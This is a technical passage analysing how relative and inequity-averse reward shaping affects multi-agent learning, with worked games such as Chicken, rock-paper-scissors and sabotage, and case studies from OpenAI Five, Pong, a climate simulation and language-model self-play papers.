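The argument depends on the answers being separate. It would fail if several copies of a model edited the same files or drew on the same budget. It would also fail if a grader read all the answers side by side, since one answer could then include text that made the others look worse. In those cases the second part of the gradient would no longer be zero.

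### When subtraction reduces noise

Even a harmless baseline can be useful, because it can make the training signal less noisy. Suppose both agents' rewards have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

variance of a − κb = σ²(1 + κ² − 2κρ)

This is less than σ² only if ρ is greater than κ/2. The table gives the variance of the shaped reward as a multiple of the raw reward's variance.

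| κ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The variance is lowest when κ equals ρ. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, any subtraction adds noise, and subtracting the rival's full reward (κ = 1) doubles the variance. If the rival's rewards have twice the standard deviation of the agent's own, the correlation must exceed κ, instead of κ/2, for subtraction to reduce the variance.

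Subtraction can be unsafe even when the rewards are highly correlated. If the two villagers in the forest game always make the same choice, their rewards are perfectly correlated and the full difference has no variance, but only because it leaves out the state of the forest. Many algorithms already subtract an estimate of how good the current state is, which removes predictable variation without changing the incentives.

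### Matched outcomes cancel

A single gradient gives only the next step. To follow learning over time, researchers often use replicator dynamics, an equation in which actions that earn more than average become more frequent:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (reward of action i − average reward)

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i. The equation comes from evolutionary biology, but it also describes simple learners. In Cross learning, for example, an agent that receives a reward r for an action raises that action's probability by a fraction αr of the distance to 1. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.62. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) restates an earlier proof that this rule follows replicator dynamics as α approaches zero.

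*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) finds the same term in several other algorithms, including a form of Q-learning. Gradient ascent also compares each action's reward with an average, but gives all actions equal weight, while replicator dynamics weights each action by its current probability. With two actions, both methods move in the same direction at different speeds.

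Consider any symmetric game with two actions, A and B. The table shows an agent's own raw reward.

| | Rival plays A | Rival plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | s | u |
| **Agent plays B** | v | w |

When both agents play A, each earns s, so the full difference is s − s = 0. When both play B, it is w − w = 0. If only the agent plays A, it earns u and its rival earns v, so its shaped reward is u − v. If only the agent plays B, its shaped reward is v − u.

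Suppose the rival plays A with probability y. Then A has an expected shaped reward of (1 − y)(u − v), and B has y(v − u). The advantage of A over B is

(1 − y)(u − v) − y(v − u) = u − v

This doesn't depend on s, w or y. If x is the agent's own probability of playing A, x changes at the rate (u − v)x(1 − x). A takes over if it earns more than B when the two meet, and B takes over if A earns less. What the agents earn when they act alike doesn't affect the direction or speed of learning.

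In the stag hunt, if one agent hunts the stag while the other hunts hares, the stag hunter earns 0 and the other earns 3, so the advantage of hunting the stag is −3. It would still be −3 if a shared stag were worth 4,000 instead of 4. If u equals v, the agents learn nothing. In the coordination game from Albrecht and colleagues, where agents earn something only by matching, every full difference is zero, so no policy is better than any other.

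When κ is below 1, matched outcomes keep a fraction 1 − κ of their weight, as in the natural selection model that Karev takes from Morgan and Steiglitz.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight.

| | Second swerves | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose both drivers use the same policy, as in self-play, and swerve with probability x. With raw rewards, swerving earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x and going earns 3x − 10(1 − x) = 13x − 10. Swerving earns 11 − 12x more than going. This difference is positive when x is below 11/12 and negative above it, so the policy settles at x = 11/12, or about 92% swerving. The drivers crash in 1 of 144 meetings and earn 1.92 each on average.

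Two drivers who learn separately usually reach an equilibrium where one always swerves and the other always goes. With the rewards above, they would then earn 1 and 3. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, analysed a version of replicator dynamics that moves in separate steps. They proved that in games like Chicken, different starting policies lead to this outcome, while identical starting policies lead to the mixed equilibrium if the steps are small enough. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on repeated Chicken, and each of their ten baseline runs ended at one of the two equilibria in which only one player swerves.

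When the actions differ, swerving earns 1 and going earns 3, so under the full difference the advantage of swerving is always −2. The shared policy now changes at the rate −2x(1 − x). The log-odds of swerving fall by 2 per unit of time, so moving from 90% swerving (odds of 9:1) to 10% (odds of 1:9) takes 2 × ln 9 / 2, or about 2.2 time units.

| Time | Swerving | Meetings that crash | Average raw reward | Average shaped reward |
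|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 5% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 81% | −7.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2% | 96% | −9.5 | 0 |

Eventually every meeting ends in a crash. Time here is in the equation's own units, which don't correspond to any fixed number of training steps. The path that drivers with full-difference rewards follow doesn't depend on how bad a crash is. If a crash gave each driver a reward of −1,000 instead of −10, drivers with raw rewards would swerve 99.9% of the time, but drivers with full-difference rewards would follow the same path to certain collision at the same speed.

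Agents that learn separately still reach this result. Wang and colleagues proved that when one action is better whatever the other agent does, both learners converge to it at any step size and from any starting policies that give each action some probability. A large penalty for crashing therefore gives no protection if the designer subtracts the rival's reward in full, because both drivers receive the same penalty and the subtraction cancels it.

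At smaller weights, the crash still has some influence. The shared policy settles at a swerving probability of (11 − 13κ)/(12 − 12κ).

| κ | Swerving | Meetings that crash | Average raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.7% | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6% | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 42% | 34% | −2.1 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 56% | −4.8 |
| 11/13 or more | 0% | 100% | −10 |

Above κ = 11/13, or about 0.85, "go" is better whatever the other driver does. This matches the cost-over-harm threshold, since when the other driver goes straight, a driver who also goes straight instead of swerving loses 11 and makes the other lose 13. Most of the damage to the shared policy occurs at values of κ well below this threshold. Separate learners change suddenly at 11/13, because the outcomes in which only one driver swerves stay stable until then.

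### When play cycles

In a symmetric two-action game, the full difference gives one action a constant advantage, so play can't cycle. Play can cycle with three or more actions, or when the agents have different roles. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent shows heads or tails. The first wins if they match, and the second wins if they differ. When both mostly show heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then learns to show tails too, so the second switches back to heads.

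The standard example with three actions is rock-paper-scissors. If both agents use the same policy under replicator dynamics, the product of its three probabilities never changes. This product is 0.03 for a policy that starts at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, but 0.037 at the equilibrium of one third each, so the policy circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

A symmetric two-agent game becomes a symmetric zero-sum game when each agent's reward is the full difference between its own payoff and the other's. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, determined when play in such games is recurrent, meaning that from almost any starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Play is recurrent if some equilibrium uses every action. Otherwise, the probability of playing any action that appears in no equilibrium falls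 to zero, as happens with swerving in Chicken under this relative reward.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a similar result for two separate learners and for networks of competitors. The result covers a broad family of algorithms, and the agents can use different ones. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which the researchers call a fairly restrictive condition.

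These theorems assume continuous learning. Real algorithms take steps of finite size, and Boone and Piliouras explain that the orbits then drift outwards until the agents play nearly pure strategies most of the time. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) proves that, from a range of starting points in rock-paper-scissors, a standard learning rule with any constant step size fails to settle at the equilibrium.

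The average of play over time can converge even when play itself does not. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent's policy may be mostly rock at one time and mostly paper at another, but its average over a long period approaches one third for each move. This convergence gives little information about behaviour at any moment. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) points out that the average may converge whether play itself settles, recurs, diverges or is chaotic.

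The average shaped reward converges as well. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) includes a proof of this for zero-sum games that change over time. The average raw reward can still depend on how widely the agents cycle. Suppose the winner in rock-paper-scissors gets a raw reward of 1 and the loser 0, but two rocks get 5 each, two papers get 0 and two scissors get −20. With raw rewards, both agents choosing rock is a stable outcome worth 5 each. Taking the full difference between their rewards cancels the matched rewards and leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors. If both agents then choose each move with probability one third, they receive an average raw reward of −1.33. If their shared policy cycles instead, they match more often and receive less, approaching −5 on the widest cycles, even though their average policy and average shaped reward are unchanged.

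When κ is below 1, the game is no longer zero-sum, and even the average may fail to converge. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) discusses a 1964 game by Lloyd Shapley in which learners spiral away from the only equilibrium and into a cycle of six outcomes. Earlier work had shown that averages over cycles of more than four outcomes don't converge in two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou found an efficient test for whether a cycle is stable, meaning that agents keep following it despite small disturbances. The test gives the same answer for replicator dynamics and for agents that always move towards their best response.

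### What makes play settle

Researchers have several reasons to want the current policy to converge, a property known as last-iterate convergence. One is that the average policy can be hard to use. Tables of probabilities are easy to average, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averages are also slow to respond to change. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one matchup had a payoff of 6 instead of 1, with a different matchup chosen every 3,000 steps. Methods based on averaging slowed down sharply after each change, because all their earlier play had centred on the old equilibrium.

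Making each agent look slightly ahead can stop the cycling. Extra-gradient methods take a trial step, measure the gradient there, and use it to update from the original position. Optimistic gradient methods skip the trial step and extrapolate from the previous gradient instead. Both converge in two-player zero-sum games, though *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best possible speed of convergence is not fully understood even in these games.

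Another way is to change which actions gain probability. Replicator dynamics multiplies an action's existing probability, so rare actions recover slowly. Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics adds probability to any action that would do better than average, however rare it is, and converges in zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues built a learning algorithm that follows BNN dynamics, and it adapted quickly in the changing game. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) also uses BNN dynamics to obtain last-iterate convergence without adding a penalty to the agents' rewards.

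A third way is to reward exploration. The usual model is smooth Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/T). The exploration rate T determines how often it picks actions that look worse. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved that if every agent has a positive exploration rate, these learners always converge to a quantal response equilibrium in a broad class of zero-sum network games. At this equilibrium, each agent's probabilities follow the exponential rule given what the others do. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends the study of last-iterate convergence to networks of competitors whose actions also change the state of the game.

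Convergence takes longer when agents see only the rewards of the actions they choose. Fiegel and colleagues proved that if neither agent sees the other's actions, their current policies can't converge as fast as their average policies can. As one agent approaches its equilibrium strategy, its rival's actions become almost equally good, so the rival can learn little from comparing them. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that seeing the opponent's actions removes this disadvantage. The rates below describe how the distance from equilibrium shrinks with the number of rounds, t.

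| What converges | Best rate | Rounds needed to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Current policy, on average across runs | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Current policy, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Current policy, opponent's actions visible | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

A designer who subtracts one agent's reward from another's already has data on both, so making the actions visible would often be easy.

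Agents may converge to equilibrium without settling on a single fixed policy. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) studied agents that always play the best response to their opponent's past behaviour. If a player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every action, that player's average behaviour reaches the region but never settles at one point in it, unless the player starts inside the region.

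None of these methods improves the outcome in raw rewards. They bring agents to an equilibrium of the shaped game, which for Chicken under the full difference is a crash. Exploration makes crashes slightly less frequent. At T = 1, the drivers swerve 12% of the time, but only because they sometimes choose an action they estimate to be worse.

### Games close to zero-sum

A designer may choose a κ slightly below 1 so that shared losses still affect the reward. The convergence results for zero-sum games then no longer apply directly. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) note in *Beyond Strict Competition* that even a slight departure from a zero-sum game can make learning chaotic, but they prove that smooth Q-learning stays near the zero-sum prediction.

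They measure the distance δ between two games by the largest difference, across all situations, in what an agent gains by changing its policy. With N agents and a lowest exploration rate of T, play in a game less than δ away from a zero-sum game ends up within

Nδ/T

of the zero-sum game's quantal response equilibrium. This bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Play may never settle inside the region, but it can't leave.

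The subtraction rule gives a simple value for δ. Since

a − κb = (a − b) + (1 − κ)b

the distance from the full-difference game is 1 − κ times the largest change an agent can make to its rival's raw reward. In Chicken, that change is 13, from 3 to −10. At κ = 0.95 the distance is 0.65, and with T = 1 the theorem puts play within about 1.3 of the full-difference equilibrium. The actual divergence is only 0.035, since the drivers swerve 19% of the time instead of 12%. The guarantee is therefore very loose in this case, and the behaviour is nearly as destructive as at κ = 1.

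Hussain and colleagues tested the theorem on small networks. In a zero-sum game with three agents in a chain, they changed the rewards by increasing amounts, and the learners settled further from the original equilibrium as δ rose from 0.75 to 2. When they instead added fresh noise to the rewards every 50 iterations, play never settled but stayed in the region around that equilibrium. In another three-agent game, further from zero-sum, the guaranteed region covered every possible policy at low exploration rates, so the theorem didn't narrow down where play could go. Raising the exploration rate T shrinks the region, but it also makes the agents act more randomly and respond less to their rewards.

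## What happened when game-playing agents were trained on relative rewards?

### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game, winning both its games of Dota 2 against Team OG. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It trained by self-play for ten months, playing 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones.

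*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the rewards used to train a system to play Dota 2. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and the system makes some 20,000 decisions for each hero, so the researchers rewarded not only winning but also things during the match that human players generally consider good. Every hero on the team received 5 for a win, and each hero lost 1 for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold it earned. Early in a match, about 830 gold was worth as much as a win. The researchers reduced the value of everything except winning by 40% every ten minutes, because the large rewards at the end of a match would otherwise have dominated learning.

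With these rewards, two teams could both do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. To rule out such positive-sum situations, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Berner and colleagues justify this on the grounds that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team must hurt the other.

The ten rewards then add up to zero. Suppose the heroes on one team earn 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2, and their enemies earn 1 each. Subtracting the enemies' average of 1 from each hero's reward leaves 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 5. Subtracting 2 from each enemy's reward leaves −1 five times, or −5. This works for any numbers, because subtracting a team's average five times is the same as subtracting its total.

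The subtraction also rewards heroes for events they had no part in. When a hero dies and loses 1 point of reward, its team's average falls by 0.2, so each of the five opposing heroes gains 0.2, even those on the far side of the map.

Heroes on the same team do not subtract each other's rewards. Instead, a setting called team spirit, τ, determines how much they share:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

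If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the hero keeps the whole reward at τ = 0. At τ = 0.5, the hero receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Sharing rewards within a team doesn't change the team's total, so the ten heroes' rewards still add up to zero.

The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, where heroes fully share their rewards, because a team wins or loses together. But sharing makes it harder to tell which of a hero's actions helped. In tests of early training, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The researchers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training.

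Berner and colleagues report no run that removed only the subtraction. They tested team spirit, batch size, the number of heroes and several other choices, but they explain that testing everything was impractical and that they set many details without full tests. The closest experiment was a small run that rewarded only wins and losses, which is a zero-sum reward without any subtraction. Those agents learned to beat a scripted program consistently, though they needed much more training than agents with the full reward. Since this run removed all the intermediate rewards at once, it can't show what the subtraction contributed. OpenAI Five's agents became extremely good at a contest with a full-difference reward, but these experiments don't establish that they needed one.

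Making the rewards zero-sum didn't make them equivalent to winning. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original. Both versions earned about the same shaped reward, which the researchers believe is why training had not produced this improvement. The average shaped reward is always zero in self-play, so they tracked progress by rating each version on its results against a pool of 83 reference agents.

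### Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) systematically varied the reward in an older and much smaller experiment, reported in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained pairs of agents on Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each agent controlled its paddle with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much reward each possible action will bring. Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps.

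An agent that missed the ball always received −1, while the researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from 1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1 both agents receive −1 whenever either misses, so both benefit from keeping the ball in play.

The table gives results from the preprint of *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015). The published version rescaled the rewards to make the training signal equally strong at every setting, and it describes the same overall pattern.

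| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Hits per rally | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies became much longer only at the two most cooperative settings, where both agents sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across, which could go on indefinitely. This didn't happen in every rally, so the average lengths of 410 and 655 have standard deviations of more than 500. Wall bounces fell almost to zero at the same settings. The researchers treat wall bounces as a sign of aggressive play because a ball that comes in at an angle is harder to return.

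Keeping the ball in play forever is also the best outcome when the reward for scoring is −0.25 or −0.5, but the agents didn't learn to do this. Tampuu and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that expects the rally to end soon does better to score and lose 0.25 than to miss and lose 1.

The agent that has just scored must serve to restart the game. When the reward for scoring, ρ, was zero or negative, the agents stopped serving. A new rally could bring them penalties but no positive reward, so they waited until one of their occasional random actions launched the ball, which took about 400 frames on average. When ρ was positive, serving could be worthwhile. If an agent wins the next point with probability p and conceding carries a penalty of 1, its average reward from serving is pρ − (1 − p), ignoring later points. This is positive when p exceeds 1/(1 + ρ), which is 50% at ρ = 1, 67%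 at 0.5 and 80% at 0.25. Accordingly, the agents took longer to serve as ρ fell.

The two rewards for a point add up to ρ − 1, so the game is zero-sum only when ρ = 1. Lowering ρ from 1 to −1 narrows the gap between the scorer's reward and the other agent's from 2 to 0, but it also increases their joint loss from 0 to 2. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The spread in the results comes from ten games between the trained networks, so it doesn't indicate how much a second training run would have differed.

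Even so, the settings match the subtraction rule exactly. Suppose an agent's raw reward is −1 when it misses and 0 when it scores. If each agent subtracts κ times its rival's raw reward, the scorer receives 0 − κ × (−1) = κ, and the agent that missed receives −1 − κ × 0 = −1. These are the Pong rewards with ρ = κ. On this reading, agents that learn from their raw rewards avoid a game in which every point gives one agent −1 and the other 0. Agents trained on the full difference (κ = 1) restart the game within 114 frames because a rival's loss counts as a gain, so the pair's total raw reward falls faster.

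### Contests and other games

In ordinary Pong, of course, we want the agents to play. Relative rewards do little damage in a contest because the rival's loss is already the agent's gain. If the two raw rewards always add up to a constant C, then b = C − a, and

a − κb = a − κ(C − a) = (1 + κ)a − κC

When two players' rewards always add up to the same total, subtracting κ times the opponent's reward only rescales a player's raw reward and shifts it by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. In chess with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, κ = 0.5 gives 1, 0.25 and −0.5, and a draw is still exactly halfway between a win and a loss. No action can lower both players' rewards, so the subtraction can't hide a shared loss.

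In Dota 2, one team wins and the other loses. The intermediate rewards, such as those for gold, were not zero-sum, but the researchers valued gold only as a means of winning, so cancelling the part that both teams earned did no harm. If they had also wanted short matches and penalized every hero for each minute of play, subtracting the other team's rewards would have cancelled the penalty.

Two tasks in Samvelyan (2024), *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, show the same contrast. In laser tag, one agent gets +1 and the other −1, so subtracting the rival's reward would only double each reward. In a car race, both drivers earn a reward for each section of track, and the first to reach it earns more. With a full-difference reward, two drivers who took turns reaching sections first would each total zero, the same as if neither had moved.

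Methods that work in contests can also fail elsewhere for reasons unrelated to subtraction. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out that agents can reach an equilibrium in competitive games by learning to beat suitable mixtures of past opponents, much as OpenAI Five did. In general-sum games, many equilibria are also the worst outcomes for everyone, so the same procedure can lead agents to those outcomes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that cooperation has no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. In a social dilemma, an agent needs to cooperate but also to stop when its partner exploits it, and an agent trained only on contests has no opportunity to learn either behavior.

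### A climate simulation

Climate policy isn't a zero-sum problem. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) trained agents in a simple model of the economy and the climate. Each agent represents something like a country, with its own economic output and knowledge about renewable energy, but all the agents share one atmosphere. Every simulated year, an agent can carry on as before, halve its economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, or do both. A run succeeds if the world reaches high output with no excess carbon. It fails if carbon rises above a set limit or output falls below a set minimum.

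When every agent's reward increased with its distance from these limits, groups of six and eight agents succeeded in 90% to 94% of runs. Each figure comes from only two training runs, but smaller groups showed the same pattern.

The researchers then gave some agents different goals. Agents rewarded only for economic output still sometimes succeeded, because carbon damages the economy in this model, which gave them a reason to limit it. An agent rewarded for increasing carbon overrode its partner's efforts to avoid the increase. Agents with opposing goals like these rarely reached the good outcome.

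Rudd-Jones and colleagues call this competition, but none of their agents subtracted another's reward. An agent rewarded for more carbon gets that reward whether or not its partner is harmed. The experiment shows that conflicting goals can ruin a shared environment, but it provides no direct evidence about relative rewards. Their results also show that agents can fail more often without competing. When two agents had the same reward formula but carbon did less damage to one agent's economy, that agent earned more and the pair succeeded less often.

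We can still work out that subtracting one agent's full reward from the other's would remove the carbon term in this model. The successful agents' reward is a sum of three squared distances, one each for carbon, output and renewable knowledge. Both agents share the same atmosphere, so their carbon terms are identical and cancel. Carbon would then matter only through its effect on the two economies.

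A worse problem is that the full-difference reward gives an agent that is behind its rival an incentive to push carbon over its limit. Crossing the limit ends the run and gives both agents 0, which is better for the trailing agent than its negative reward. The original reward is never negative, so it gives neither agent this incentive. A direct test would be to train the same agents at several values of κ and count how often they succeed.

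### Language models

*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. Researchers now use self-play to train language models, and many of the newer systems rely on zero-sum games, but others, such as R-Zero, don't. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems for another to solve, and the setter is rewarded when the solver is uncertain, not for outscoring it.

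*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play both sides of three games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. The winner received 1, the loser −1, and both received 0 for a draw. After 400 training steps, the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had not trained on any such problems. The same model averaged 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

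The choice of opponent mattered. When a model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. The self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier throughout training, so it always had a well-matched opponent. Tampuu and colleagues had seen a similar advantage in Pong, where an agent trained against another learner beat one trained against the game's built-in program by an average of 21 points to 2.

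Self-play also complicates learning because the average reward over both sides is always zero, even when one side has an advantage. If the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its opponent's is −0.2. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracted it from that side's rewards. In this example, a win by the first player counts as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a win by the second as 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its test scores fell from 44% to 40%.

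*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang et al., October 2026) extended this approach to many more games. A language model wrote the rules of 26 new games, while fixed code assigned the rewards so that every game was zero-sum. A second model independently programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game on which the two implementations disagreed. Including the original three games and variations in rules, size and notation, there were 336 versions.

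The model first learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, then trained by playing against itself for reward. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 reasoning tests.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitation, all games | 62.5 |
| Imitation and self-play, all games | 64.9 |

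Imitation accounts for 17.0 points of the improvement and self-play for 2.4. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. When Li and colleagues removed the larger model's written reasoning from the examples and kept only its moves, the score fell to 28.8, well below that of the untrained model, so the reasoning was essential.

The main comparisons in both papers vary the games, the opponents or the learning method. None of them tests zero-sum rewards against other rewards on the same games, so we can't attribute the gains to competition itself. Both papers also test problem solving rather than how a model treats a partner.

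That omission matters most for the negotiation games, because a trade can benefit both sides. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two players exchange five kinds of goods that each values differently. Whoever ends with the more valuable collection wins, and the game is a draw if the values are equal or the players run out of turns. These rules turn a general-sum game into a contest. Suppose one player values its goods at 50 and the other values its own at 48. A trade that raised these values to 60 and 62 would add 24 in total value, but the first player should refuse it because it would turn a win into a loss.

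Wang and colleagues found that self-play tended to stall in such games. After a short exploration period, nearly every match between copies of the model ended the same way. The running average then matched the reward, so subtracting it left the model almost nothing to learn from. In the negotiation game, the model played longer games as training went on but won less often against a fixed opponent. The researchers blame the enormous number of things a player can say, which makes good strategies hard to find.

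DEPT detects this situation and changes the amount it subtracts, so that the usual result earns less and rare results earn more. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this amount depends on how the match ended, so it changes what the model is encouraged to do. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average win rate against three commercial models. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word, and in Two Dollar, the players bargain over a fixed sum.

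| Game | Untrained | SPIRAL's method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 3% | 46% | 57% |
| Negotiation | 1% | 17% | 32% |
| Two Dollar | 2% | 28% | 34% |

DEPT nearly doubled the win rate in negotiation, but win rate measures only which side came out ahead. A model could reach the same win rate by making trades that benefit both sides or by blocking every trade that would help its opponent more.

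## What does penalising the lower-reward agent do?

Subtracting a rival's reward cancels out losses that both agents share. Penalising only the agent with the lower reward keeps those losses in the objective, because agents with equal rewards receive no penalty. The penalty can still make causing harm worthwhile, but only for an agent that is behind or would otherwise fall behind. In some environments, it even leads agents to protect a shared resource.

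### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known version in 1999, as a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. If two agents have raw rewards a and b, the first receives

a − α × max(b − a, 0) − β × max(a − b, 0)

The term max(b − a, 0) is how far the agent is behind, or zero if it isn't behind. α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. In the forest game, the penalty of half the gap corresponds to α = 0.5 and β = 0. With β = 0.1, a villager who earned 4 while the other earned 1 would also be penalised, and would receive 3.7. With N agents, the formula adds up the gaps between the agent and each of the others, then divides by N − 1.

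*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead (α > β), but Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

An agent that is behind has a negative lead, so the penalty is the same as a bonus of α times its lead. While it stays behind, it has the same incentives as an agent that subtracts its rival's reward with κ = α/(1 + α), which is 0.83 at α = 5. An agent that is ahead receives (1 − β)a + βb, which gives it a reason to help its rival unless β is zero, in which case it receives its raw reward. The same agent can be competitive when it is behind and indifferent or generous when it is ahead.

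### The sabotage game with a penalty

In the sabotage game, sabotage lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and its rival's by 2. Under subtraction, sabotage raises the agent's shaped reward once κ exceeds 0.5. The table gives an agent's shaped reward under a different rule, which penalises the agent by α times the gap when it is behind and applies no penalty when it is ahead.

| | Rival works | Rival sabotages |
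|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 3 | 1 − α |
| **Agent sabotages** | 2 | 0 |

If both agents work, one that switches to sabotage gets a raw reward of 2 while its rival gets 1. It gets no bonus for being ahead, and its own reward falls from 3 to 2, so mutual work is stable at any α. If both sabotage, an agent that switches to work earns 1 while its rival earns 2, so its shaped reward is 1 − α. When α is at least 1, this is no better than the 0 it got from mutual sabotage, so mutual sabotage is also stable.

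Above α = 1, working is the better choice only if the rival works with probability greater than 1 − 1/α. This threshold is 50% at α = 2 and 80% at α = 5. If two agents begin training by choosing at random, so that each works half the time, they learn to work if α is below 2 and to sabotage if it is above 2. Agents that already work more than 90% of the time keep working at any α up to 10.

If the lower-reward agent receives a fixed penalty L regardless of the size of the gap, the table is the same with L in place of α, because the gap is exactly 1 whenever only one agent sabotages. Mutual sabotage is therefore stable when L is at least 1.

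So far, agents that choose the same action earn exactly the same reward. In practice, small random differences usually put one slightly behind. If each agent is equally likely to be behind, each loses L/2 on average.

| | Rival works | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 3 − L/2 | 1 − L |
| **Agent sabotages** | 2 | −L/2 |

Sabotage still lowers the agent's raw reward by 1, but now it also reduces the expected penalty by L/2, whatever the rival does. Working is therefore always better when L is below 2. When L is above 2, sabotage is always better, so the agents end up sabotaging each other even if they started out working.

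| Penalty | Exact ties | Ties broken by slight noise |
|---|---|---|
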